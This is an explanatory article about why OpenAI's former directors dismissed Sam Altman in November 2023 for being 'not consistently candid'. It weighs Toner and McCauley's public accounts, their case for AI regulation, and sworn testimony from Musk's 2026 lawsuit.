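# How OpenAI's former directors explained the charge that Sam Altman was "not consistently candid"

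## What was Sam Altman accused of, and who accused him?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed him, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. Within five days, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board.

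Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, publicly explained the decision in May 2024. Bret Taylor, the new chair of the board, responded by citing an outside law firm's review of the affair. Several of the people involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others and then fallen out with them. Their testimony became public in 2025 and 2026. All of this explanation concerns one short sentence, and readers need to know what sort of board wrote it to judge it.

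### A nonprofit board over a for-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches or outdoes people at most kinds of work), benefits all of humanity. The founders came to believe that a nonprofit could not raise enough money or attract enough researchers, so in 2019 they set up a company under it. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company in the announcement *OpenAI LP*. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the amount invested for first-round investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

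The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to its charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

By 2023 the structure had more layers, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion for a minority stake in the operating company. That bought it no say over the board. Confino (2023) pointed out, three days after the dismissal, that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, still could not tell OpenAI what to do, because its directors did not answer to shareholders. Their legal duty ran to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. (OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation now holds about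 a quarter of a more conventional company.)

OpenAI's board had a great deal of formal power but few independent ways to find things out. Half of the directors in November 2023 did not work at the company. To judge whether it was serving its mission, they needed to know what it was about to release, what safety checks it had run and where its executives had personal financial interests. Outside directors ordinarily learn such things from management, and the chief executive has more influence than anyone over what management passes on. In an ordinary company, big shareholders also press for information, but OpenAI's directors could hardly rely on investors for this, since the board existed partly to resist investor pressure. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, describes the directors who removed Altman as apparently worried about their growing inability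 to supervise him.

The outside directors did not depend entirely on Altman, because two other OpenAI executives sat on the board. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the case against Altman began in part when one of those executives, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, confided some concerns of his own.

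The prior board (the board as of 17 November 2023) had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman.

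OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove a colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four directors voted to remove Altman, the minimum needed on a board of six, so the three outside directors could not have done it without Sutskever. If Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had not left earlier in 2023, the board would have had nine members and four votes would have been one short.

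### The statement of 17 November

OpenAI announced the decision on its website in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023). The board gave its reasons for Altman's departure in two sentences. It wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It added that it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI".

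The first sentence contains the charge that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the directors and that this hindered their work as supervisors. It doesn't mention fraud or an unsafe product, but it doesn't rule them out. "Not consistently candid" could cover anything from a direct lie to a fact that Altman kept to himself until the directors heard it from someone else.

The board did not say what Altman had been less than candid about, and it cited no incident or date. It did not explain who had carried out the review or what they had looked at. Its post also did not record who voted, though it narrowed the possibilities by listing Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the remaining directors and announcing that Brockman was stepping down as chairman.

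The post also left out that two senior executives had brought complaints about Altman to the board, which nobody outside could have known at the time. Later reporting and testimony identified them as Sutskever and Murati. The post presents Murati as Altman's natural successor.

Reporters soon offered other explanations for the dismissal: a dispute over AI safety, the speed at which Altman was turning research into products, his efforts to raise money for an AI chip business, and a research project called Q*. Some of these may have mattered to some of the directors, but the board did not give any of them as its reason.

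### Five days

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at about noon in California, minutes before it took effect. Microsoft had little notice. Brockman was supposed to lose the chairmanship and stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. Fortune (2023) quoted his note to employees, "Based on today's news, I quit". The director of research, Jakub Pachocki, and two other researchers then resigned too.

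By Saturday the directors were discussing whether to take Altman back. They agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but then let the deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. According to press reports from that weekend, one condition for Altman's return was that the board clear him of wrongdoing. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Shear replaced Murati, who had just succeeded Altman and had been trying to rehire him.

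On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The same day 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and complaining that the directors had produced no evidence for their charge. Sutskever, one of the directors the letter asked to resign, signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he testified at the trial in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. This explains why he wanted Altman back, but it does not retract what he had told the other directors.

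The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but not yet as a director, and Brockman also came back without his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman had insisted that everyone who voted to remove him should go, but D'Angelo stayed, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists him as a director. Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined the board as chair, and the economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct, which was the settlement's only concrete promise to people who wanted to know what lay behind the candor charge. Lawyers from the firm WilmerHale later carried it out.

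### What came out afterwards

The explanations came out over two and a half years. Those up to May 2024 were voluntary statements, in which the speakers chose what to include. The material from October 2025 onward is mostly sworn, and some of it comes from depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial.

- December 2023: Toner gives an interview to The Wall Street Journal.
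- 8 March 2024: OpenAI publishes a summary of the WilmerHale review, which Taylor and Summers had overseen as a special committee of the board, and announces that Altman is rejoining the board.
- 26 May 2024: The Economist publishes an op-ed by Toner and McCauley.
- 28 May 2024: The TED AI Show, a podcast, releases an interview in which Toner gives examples of the conduct behind the charge. Taylor responds in a statement.
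- 30 May 2024: The Economist publishes a reply to the op-ed by Taylor and Summers.
- October 2025: Sutskever gives a deposition in Musk's lawsuit.
- January 2026: Depositions from the lawsuit, until then under seal, become public.
- April and May 2026: The lawsuit goes to trial in Oakland, California. Jurors see recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley, and hear from Sutskever and Altman.

Toner and McCauley made their public case well before anyone could compare it with sworn accounts from the others. Taylor and Summers also replied before those accounts were available, but they could draw on the review's findings.

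### The Musk trial

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a money-making business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men removed from their posts, the for-profit company dismantled, and the defendants to give up a sum that news reports put at $134 billion or $150 billion. None of these claims depended on whether Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023. His honesty came up because jurors had to choose between his account of OpenAI's history and Musk's, and Musk's lawyers tried to discredit him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes a cross-examination in which they cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner against him. In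 her recorded testimony, Toner had attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Altman responded to the attacks by saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI.

The jury dismissed Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI because it decided he had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He had known about the acts he complained of more than three years before he sued.

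Some coverage makes the verdict sound broader than it was. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* opens with a finding that OpenAI and its founders were "not liable" for breaching the trust, which could be read as a ruling that they had done nothing wrong. The article then explains that both claims were rejected under the statute of limitations. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports more exactly that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) includes an image of the form and confirms that they answered only the questions about timing.

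The jury was also only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict immediately and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, again referring to the deadline. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial covered only three of his dozens of claims, which the judge had picked for an early hearing, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

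The jurors gave no view on whether Altman was truthful, in 2023 or on the witness stand, so OpenAI cannot fairly cite its win as a finding that he was. A win for Musk would not have settled the candor charge either, because whether a company's leaders abandoned a charitable mission is a separate question from whether they misled their board. The testimony is more useful because witnesses gave it under oath, lawyers for both sides could question them, and much of it comes from people who had said little or nothing in public about what they told the board. But Musk, a business rival of OpenAI, had a strong incentive to show the jury the most damaging passages.

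## What did Toner and McCauley argue in The Economist?

In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, published on 26 May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued mainly for regulation. They concluded that nobody should count on private companies building the most advanced AI to serve both their shareholders and the wider world, and cited what had happened at OpenAI as evidence. Only a few sentences explain why they dismissed Altman.

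### The argument

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and Toner in 2021. Both were "cautiously optimistic" that the way the company governed itself could become a model for other AI developers. In 2024 they still thought that OpenAI, with its nonprofit board in charge of the business, had been the best candidate for self-governance. They reasoned that if it could not govern itself, no company could.

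Toner and McCauley wrote that by 2023 the board was finding it increasingly hard to uphold OpenAI's mission because of Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) quotes them as saying that this behaviour had "undermined the board’s oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". They added that several senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

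Toner and McCauley presented the dismissal as an attempt to "salvage" the structure, a word DiBenedetto highlights in *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency*. The attempt failed. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left, and the company disbanded their team. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Toner and McCauley thought that Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance".

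Some later testimony fits the op-ed's forecast. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in the Musk trial she had worried that the directors who arrived after November 2023 lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She said she left after learning at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team, which studied the risks of AGI. However, Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and a company can close a team for many reasons.

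From this, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments must start building regulation now. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports that they also conceded that badly designed laws could hold back competition and innovation by burdening small companies. They wanted policymakers to write the rules independently of the leading AI companies, and to watch for loopholes and for "moats", meaning rules that shield established companies from new rivals. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulator. Alongside this warning, Business Insider mentioned an AI safety advisory board that the US Department of Homeland Security had announced that April, whose 22 members included Altman and the chief executives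 of Nvidia and Alphabet.

### Does the case for regulation depend on what Altman did?

Toner and McCauley blamed the board's difficulties on Altman's behaviour, then drew a conclusion about profit. This leaves a gap in their argument, because a chief executive can mislead his directors for reasons that have nothing to do with money. Altman had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI.

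The role of profit is clearer after the dismissal. Microsoft had a large investment to protect when it offered Altman a job. OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. These interests helped to defeat the board, but they were probably not the whole explanation. Some employees presumably signed the letter against the board out of loyalty to Altman or because everyone around them was signing.

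Even if Altman had been perfectly candid and the four directors had misjudged him, the board would still have discovered that it could not enforce a decision against the opposition of its staff and its largest investor. That would still have been a reason to worry about self-governance. If the directors were right about Altman and the dismissal had held, people would probably cite OpenAI today as proof that a company can police itself.

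So the case for regulation rests far more on the board's defeat than on the candor charge. A reader who opposes an AI regulator can believe everything the former directors said about Altman and conclude that OpenAI needed a different chief executive. The directors' politics are therefore a poor reason to believe or disbelieve what they said about him.

The two halves of the op-ed connect at one point, the outside directors' reliance on management for information. A regulator that could legally demand documents and punish false answers would have less need to take a chief executive's word. That would have been a good argument for outside oversight, and Altman's alleged conduct would have been directly relevant to it. Toner and McCauley came close to making it when they wrote that self-regulation without external oversight would end up "unenforceable", a line that DiBenedetto quotes. But they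 emphasized "immense profit incentives", the part of their case that their evidence about Altman supports least.

### From one company to all of them

Toner and McCauley's conclusion about OpenAI extends to every AI company only if OpenAI had the best chance of governing itself and other companies face whatever caused it to fail.

Whether OpenAI was the best case is open to dispute. The most common legal form for a business with a social purpose is the benefit corporation, which commits to considering the public interest alongside profit. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that benefit corporations lack a strong mechanism to keep profit from taking priority, and that the custom-built structures of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are more promising. By that assessment, OpenAI was one of two leading candidates. Anthropic had set up a trust with the power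 to choose some of its directors, and nothing comparable to the events of November 2023 at OpenAI had happened there when the op-ed appeared.

Another Lawfare contributor thought OpenAI's structure was nearly incoherent, "a Russian doll of alternating research and profit-driven entities", and that the research and profit motives were bound to conflict once the company went commercial. This matches Toner and McCauley's explanation of why OpenAI failed. But it weakens their claim that OpenAI was the company most likely to succeed, and the failure of a muddled structure is weak evidence that clearer ones would fail too.

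A more damaging answer is that the board botched the dismissal. An article published by IMD, a business school, in the days after Altman's return described "desperate amateurishness" in the affair. Fortune (2023) called the board "fairly small and inexperienced". Much evidence supports this view. Within three days, even the interim chief executive the directors had appointed and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal wanted Altman back. On this view, the episode shows that the board was weak, but leaves open whether a better one with the same powers could have prepared its case, found a willing successor and won.

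If that is right, the sensible response is to repair the model. A third article in Lawfare proposes protections like those of independent US government agencies. Companies could make it harder to remove the people responsible for the public interest, and could change their incentives. The article calls these modifications "relatively simple".

However, protection against removal would have done little for the directors in November 2023, because shareholders already had no power over them. The threat of mass resignation forced them out, and no bylaw can prevent that. Changing incentives might have done more, but it would have meant changing them for staff and investors as well as directors. That is a much bigger change than giving directors a secure term of office, because AI companies compete for researchers partly by offering them shares.

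The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita also doubts that better design would be enough. According to Board Agenda, he concludes from the episode that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors, and that even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the resulting slide "amoral drift". Tallarita allows that a watertight design may be possible, but says no corporate planner has yet found one. In an article on Musk's lawsuit, he warns policymakers that relying on companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

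Toner and McCauley could give a simpler reply. They wrote that self-governance cannot "reliably" withstand profit incentives, so they don't have to show that no board could ever have won. A safeguard isn't reliable if it works only when a handful of part-time directors make no serious mistakes, in public and against people with billions of dollars at stake. The board's blunders therefore support their claim as much as they weaken it.

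This reply works, but it supports a weaker claim than the op-ed's headline. It gives good grounds for not making a company's own board the public's only protection, but it doesn't show that such boards are useless. The directors were clumsy and the pressure was enormous, and we can't tell from one case which did more damage. The governance experts who spoke to Fortune in the week of the dismissal disagreed about whether the model could ever have worked. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University thought the nonprofit structure had been sensible given OpenAI's strategy, but wondered whether the pressure to make money from the technology was "just too great".

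The op-ed also makes a weak case for public regulation. Toner and McCauley described how a private safeguard failed, but that does not show that a public one would do better. Their own warnings about regulatory capture suggest one reason it might not.

Later events modestly support their argument. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with California's attorney general required the nonprofit foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year later, counts two such directors among the foundation's eleven. The second is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics call this the bare minimum. Still, the requirement came from a state official with legal authority over the nonprofit, the kind of outside pressure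 Toner and McCauley were asking for.

### What they said about Altman

The op-ed gives few facts to explain the candor charge. It describes categories of conduct but cites no dated incident, meeting, document or particular statement by Altman that the directors later found to be false. Toner and McCauley did go further than the November 2023 announcement in saying that the behaviour was long-standing, that it affected the board's oversight of key decisions and safety protocols, and that senior people inside the company had complained.

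Some coverage overstated these claims. The Decoder said in a headline that the former directors had accused Altman of creating a toxic culture of lies, but in the op-ed Toner and McCauley were reporting the senior leaders' accusation. Their own claim, qualified with "we believe", was that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight. The Decoder also wrote that they had dismissed Altman because the for-profit company was no longer serving the nonprofit's goal, but the sentence it quotes concerns only the board's ability to uphold the mission.

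The phrase about "internal safety protocols" means that the directors could not properly check how OpenAI's safety procedures were working. A board could have this complaint even if every product were safe. The phrase does not imply that OpenAI had released something dangerous, or that the directors had acted over a particular model. This distinction became important within days, when OpenAI's new board replied that product safety had not been the reason for the dismissal.

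Toner and McCauley also defended their decision on fairly narrow grounds, without proposing a rule for every chief executive. BGR's *Ex-OpenAI board members have no regrets* (2024) quotes them as standing by it "in OpenAI’s specific case", given the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect a public mission. An expert witness in the Musk trial, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, set out a similar standard. According to The Mendocino Voice, he told jurors that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board, and that it would be unacceptable for Altman to have given the directors incomplete or unreliable information. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. Because the questions he answered assumed Musk's version of the facts, his testimony bears on how a board should respond to such conduct, not on whether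 Altman engaged in it.

Toner and McCauley had stressed oversight before their May 2024 op-ed. After leaving the board, Toner said that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. On 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review, she and McCauley posted a short joint statement on X. They hoped that the new board would hold OpenAI accountable to its mission, and repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The statement did not name Altman, though it was hard to read as being about anyone else. It is blunter than the op-ed because Toner and McCauley used the words "deception" and "manipulation" themselves, rather than quoting senior leaders who spoke of lying.

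McCauley was more direct under oath. Lawyers questioned her in 2025, and parts of her deposition and Toner's became public in January 2026 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Jurors watched segments of McCauley's on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice reported that she seemed nervous and at times spoke haltingly. She said that she had joined a board "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the directors informed.

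She then described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, which covered resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. There had been "repeated crisis events", she said, "stemming from Sam’s behavior", and as a result "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, also reported that day's testimony and attributed the director's vote to concern about Altman's pattern of lies and deception.

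This is close to the op-ed, but with the distrust stated outright. McCauley also said the board was hearing that other people at OpenAI were "copying" the dishonest behaviour. If so, the directors' position was considerably worse, because a board that doubts its chief executive can normally ask the managers below him, which doesn't help much if they have become dishonest too. However, she was passing on what others had told the board, and because she co-wrote the op-ed, her testimony can't confirm it as an independent witness's could.

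OpenAI used McCauley's deposition too. Near the end of the trial, its lawyers played recorded testimony from her and from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that they wanted to show that the company's leaders had thought huge outside investment was necessary to pay for computing power. That helped OpenAI's defence, and it also fits the more pessimistic half of the op-ed. If OpenAI could not pursue its mission without billions of dollars from investors, its board was always going to face the pressure that Toner and McCauley blamed for its defeat.

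## What examples did Toner give, and how well do they stand up?

Two days after the op-ed appeared, The TED AI Show released an interview in which Toner gave some of the details the op-ed had left out. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and "in some cases outright lying to the board", according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She gave four examples and said there were others she could not share. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes a post in which Toner said that she had recorded the interview a few weeks earlier and that most of it was about AI policy.

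Toner's accusations differ in seriousness, from withholding information to lying. She used the word "lying" for only one of her four examples, Altman's attempt to get her off the board. She said he had not told the directors about the launch of ChatGPT or about an investment fund he owned. On safety, she said he had given them "inaccurate information", which could mean a lie or a mistake.

In *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, Peter Hartree (2024) went through the interview claim by claim soon after its release. He wanted specific incidents backed by documents or by credible people willing to be named. General complaints did not persuade him, because he guessed that a reporter could find five employees at almost any large company who would call the chief executive manipulative. Hartree, who disclosed that he owned some Microsoft shares, found no "smoking gun" and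 ended up thinking slightly better of Altman. But he wrote that any of the examples could become one if more evidence came out. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said that nobody had informed the board in advance: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

Altman replied the day after the interview came out. In the remarks Hartree quotes, he described ChatGPT as a "low-key" research release and said OpenAI had not expected what followed. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months. He added that the company had "of course talked a lot with our board about a release plan".

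OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, a more powerful model, and Altman was describing talks about how to release the company's technology gradually. He did not say that he had told the directors about the launch itself. The directors could have attended many such talks without learning that a chatbot was about to be released, so his reply and Toner's claim can both be true.

There is good evidence that OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported that some employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that ChatGPT was a safer version of a model already on the market. It would be unfair to judge Altman's silence by ChatGPT's later popularity. However, The Atlantic also reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not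 notice the launch. This fits Altman's description of a minor release, but it also means that those safety staff had no chance to raise any risks.

Hartree accepted Toner's claim but doubted that it mattered. He thought Altman's silence would be serious only if the board had set a rule or made clear that it expected to hear about launches, and nobody had shown that it had done either.

Jurors in the Musk trial heard Toner's sworn account of how she learned of ChatGPT's release on 6 May 2026, but reports of what she said differ. She found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live blog by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives much the same version. But Business Insider, in a report quoted in Slashdot's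 *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, wrote that she first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. The reports may describe different stages of the same events. If Business Insider is right, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" was a simplification, because at least one director heard about it from an employee. None of these reports describes Altman as the source of the news.

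Toner testified that Altman's silence about the launch hadn't surprised her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took the silence as a sign that he "was not motivated to help the board" oversee the company. Her lack of surprise makes it less likely that the board had a firm rule about launches, and suggests that the directors had put up with knowing too little for some time.

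Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Robertson and colleagues report that she said the "entire board" had done so, which she can't have meant literally, since Altman and Brockman were directors too. Zilis is also very close to Musk. She works at his company Neuralink and has four children with him. But she had left the board before the dismissal, so she had no vote of her own to defend, and she sent Altman a warm message after he lost his job.

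If Zilis is right, the directors complained soon after the launch, so Altman knew from then on that they wanted to hear about such things. That would make any later silence harder to excuse, but it doesn't show that he broke a rule in November 2022. He may have wanted to keep the directors out of it, or thought a minor product wasn't worth their time. Even so, the board existed to oversee how OpenAI released its technology, and he surely should have emailed the directors about a new way of offering it to the public.

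### The Startup Fund

Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund, although he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

OpenAI answered that Altman owned the fund in name only. In February 2024 it said that putting the fund in his name had been the easiest way to get started quickly, that this was always meant to be temporary, and that there was "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". Altman gave a different reason at the trial, which Lopatto and Field (2026) recorded in a later part of The Verge's live blog. He said he was the general partner, the partner who controls a fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and giving the position to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said he had never received any money from the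 fund. The two explanations are compatible if Altman was the most convenient person to use.

Neither contradicts Toner's main point that Altman had not told the board. In extracts from her deposition published by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, she says that Adam D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. D'Angelo emailed the board, including Altman, to understand it better, and the directors learned from the exchange that Altman owned the fund.

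Toner said the directors first worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors. The company was contributing to the fund and lending engineers' time to the startups the fund backed, and its investors might not share in the benefits. The directors then became concerned about Altman's own position, after learning that he had what Toner called "a financial stake in the fund". Her testimony conflicts with his on this point, but the two may mean different things, because a person can own and control a fund without being entitled to its profits. The fund's partnership agreement would presumably show who was entitled to the money.

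Toner's statement that Altman "constantly" claimed to have no financial interest is weaker. Hartree searched for a public example and found only narrower statements, such as Altman's remark to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. A senator had casually asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Hartree thought a short answer was reasonable, though he could see why someone might think Altman should have mentioned his indirect interests. Toner may have been thinking of what Altman told directors in private, but she did not quote any such conversation in the interview. In her deposition she called him a "supposedly independent" director, which describes how the board classified him, not what he said.

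His classification did matter, because OpenAI limited how many directors could have a financial interest in the company. Brockman and Sutskever both held equity. If a third member of the six-person board of November 2023 had also had an interest, the directors without one would no longer have been a majority. OpenAI would presumably reply that the fund did not count as a financial interest because Altman made nothing from it. But that was a question for the board, and the directors could not consider it until they knew who owned the fund.

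### Safety reviews

Toner's most serious example was also her vaguest. She said that "on multiple occasions" Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, which made it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes were working. She did not name a process, a product or a date. Hartree could say only that it might be important if someone supplied the details.

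McCauley supplied some in her deposition. A lawyer read out a list of incidents and asked her whether each had been among those behind the dismissal. According to the extracts in Heath, she agreed that three incidents involving safety reviews had contributed:

- Altman said that OpenAI's safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a review by the joint safety board.
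- He said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need to go to the safety board.

OpenAI ran the safety board with Microsoft to review models before release, and it was separate from the board of directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) also lists the India test among the directors' red flags.

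McCauley mostly answered "yes" as the lawyer described the incidents. Her answers are good evidence that the directors held the incidents against Altman, but they don't establish exactly what he said or knew. The charge about the GPT-4 enhancements depends on how many of the three the safety board had approved and whether Altman had checked. The charge about the India test depends on when he found out about it, since he could have withheld the news only if he had it.

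The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is much better, because Mira Murati gave sworn testimony about what seems to be the same episode. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not have to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then made sure the safety board reviewed the model anyway.

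The directors also had some written evidence. McCauley said of the claim about GPT-4 Turbo that "we saw screenshots to that effect". Sutskever confirmed in his own deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo containing screenshots, though these may not be the ones McCauley meant. In 2024 Hartree had looked for evidence beyond people's recollections and found none.

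Murati's testimony still doesn't rule out an innocent explanation. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or repeated advice Kwon had given about something else. Her "No" could mean that Altman lied to her, as Peters reports, or only that what he told her was false. Either way, a chief executive who passes on legal advice about skipping a safety review should report it accurately.

This evidence also does not fully support Toner's allegation that Altman misinformed the directors. He made the statement about the lawyers to Murati. It's reasonable to suspect that someone who gave his chief technology officer false information about a safety review would do the same to his board, but that is an inference. In the India case, the complaint is that he said nothing. Of McCauley's three incidents, only the one about the GPT-4 enhancements looks like a false statement to the directors themselves, and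 her one-line answer is weak evidence for it.

Musk's lawyers made the GPT-4 Turbo episode sound worse than Murati did. One of them, Steven Molo, asked the nonprofit expert David Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied, according to Piedmont Exedra, that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But if Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, the model did get its review, and OpenAI's safety process worked because a senior executive decided not to take Altman's word for it.

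Murati did not see her dispute with Altman as being about safety. She called her criticism "completely management related", and in the Business Insider report that Slashdot quotes, she said the issue was "about Sam creating chaos". This is compatible with Toner's complaint, which was about the directors' ability to check the safety processes. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. When tests are that rough, directors at least need to know which ones have been done.

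### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to its rival Anthropic. Altman was unhappy about the paper, which came out while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner said the paper's content had nothing to do with Altman's dismissal. The episode mattered, she said, because he then "started lying to other board members" to "push me off the board".

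Toner put Altman's campaign against her in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", so the episode can't have started their doubts. Hetzner wrote that things came to a head after the paper appeared, which makes the paper sound like the cause of the dismissal, but Toner said that the press had overplayed it. Altman's campaign did give Toner a personal grievance, which is a reason to look for other witnesses.

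Three publications had already reported the story from anonymous sources, and Hartree compared their wording. The New York Times reported that Altman had called other directors and told them McCauley wanted Toner removed. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported that in one conversation Altman had "left a misleading perception" that another director thought Toner should go. The New Yorker reported that some directors felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. It also quoted a person familiar with the board's discussions who accused him of "lying about what other people thought".

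If McCauley had never said anything of the kind and Altman knew it, he lied. If she had said something lukewarm about Toner and he made it sound like a firm opinion, as people trying to build a majority often do, he misled his colleagues but could tell himself that he was only summarising.

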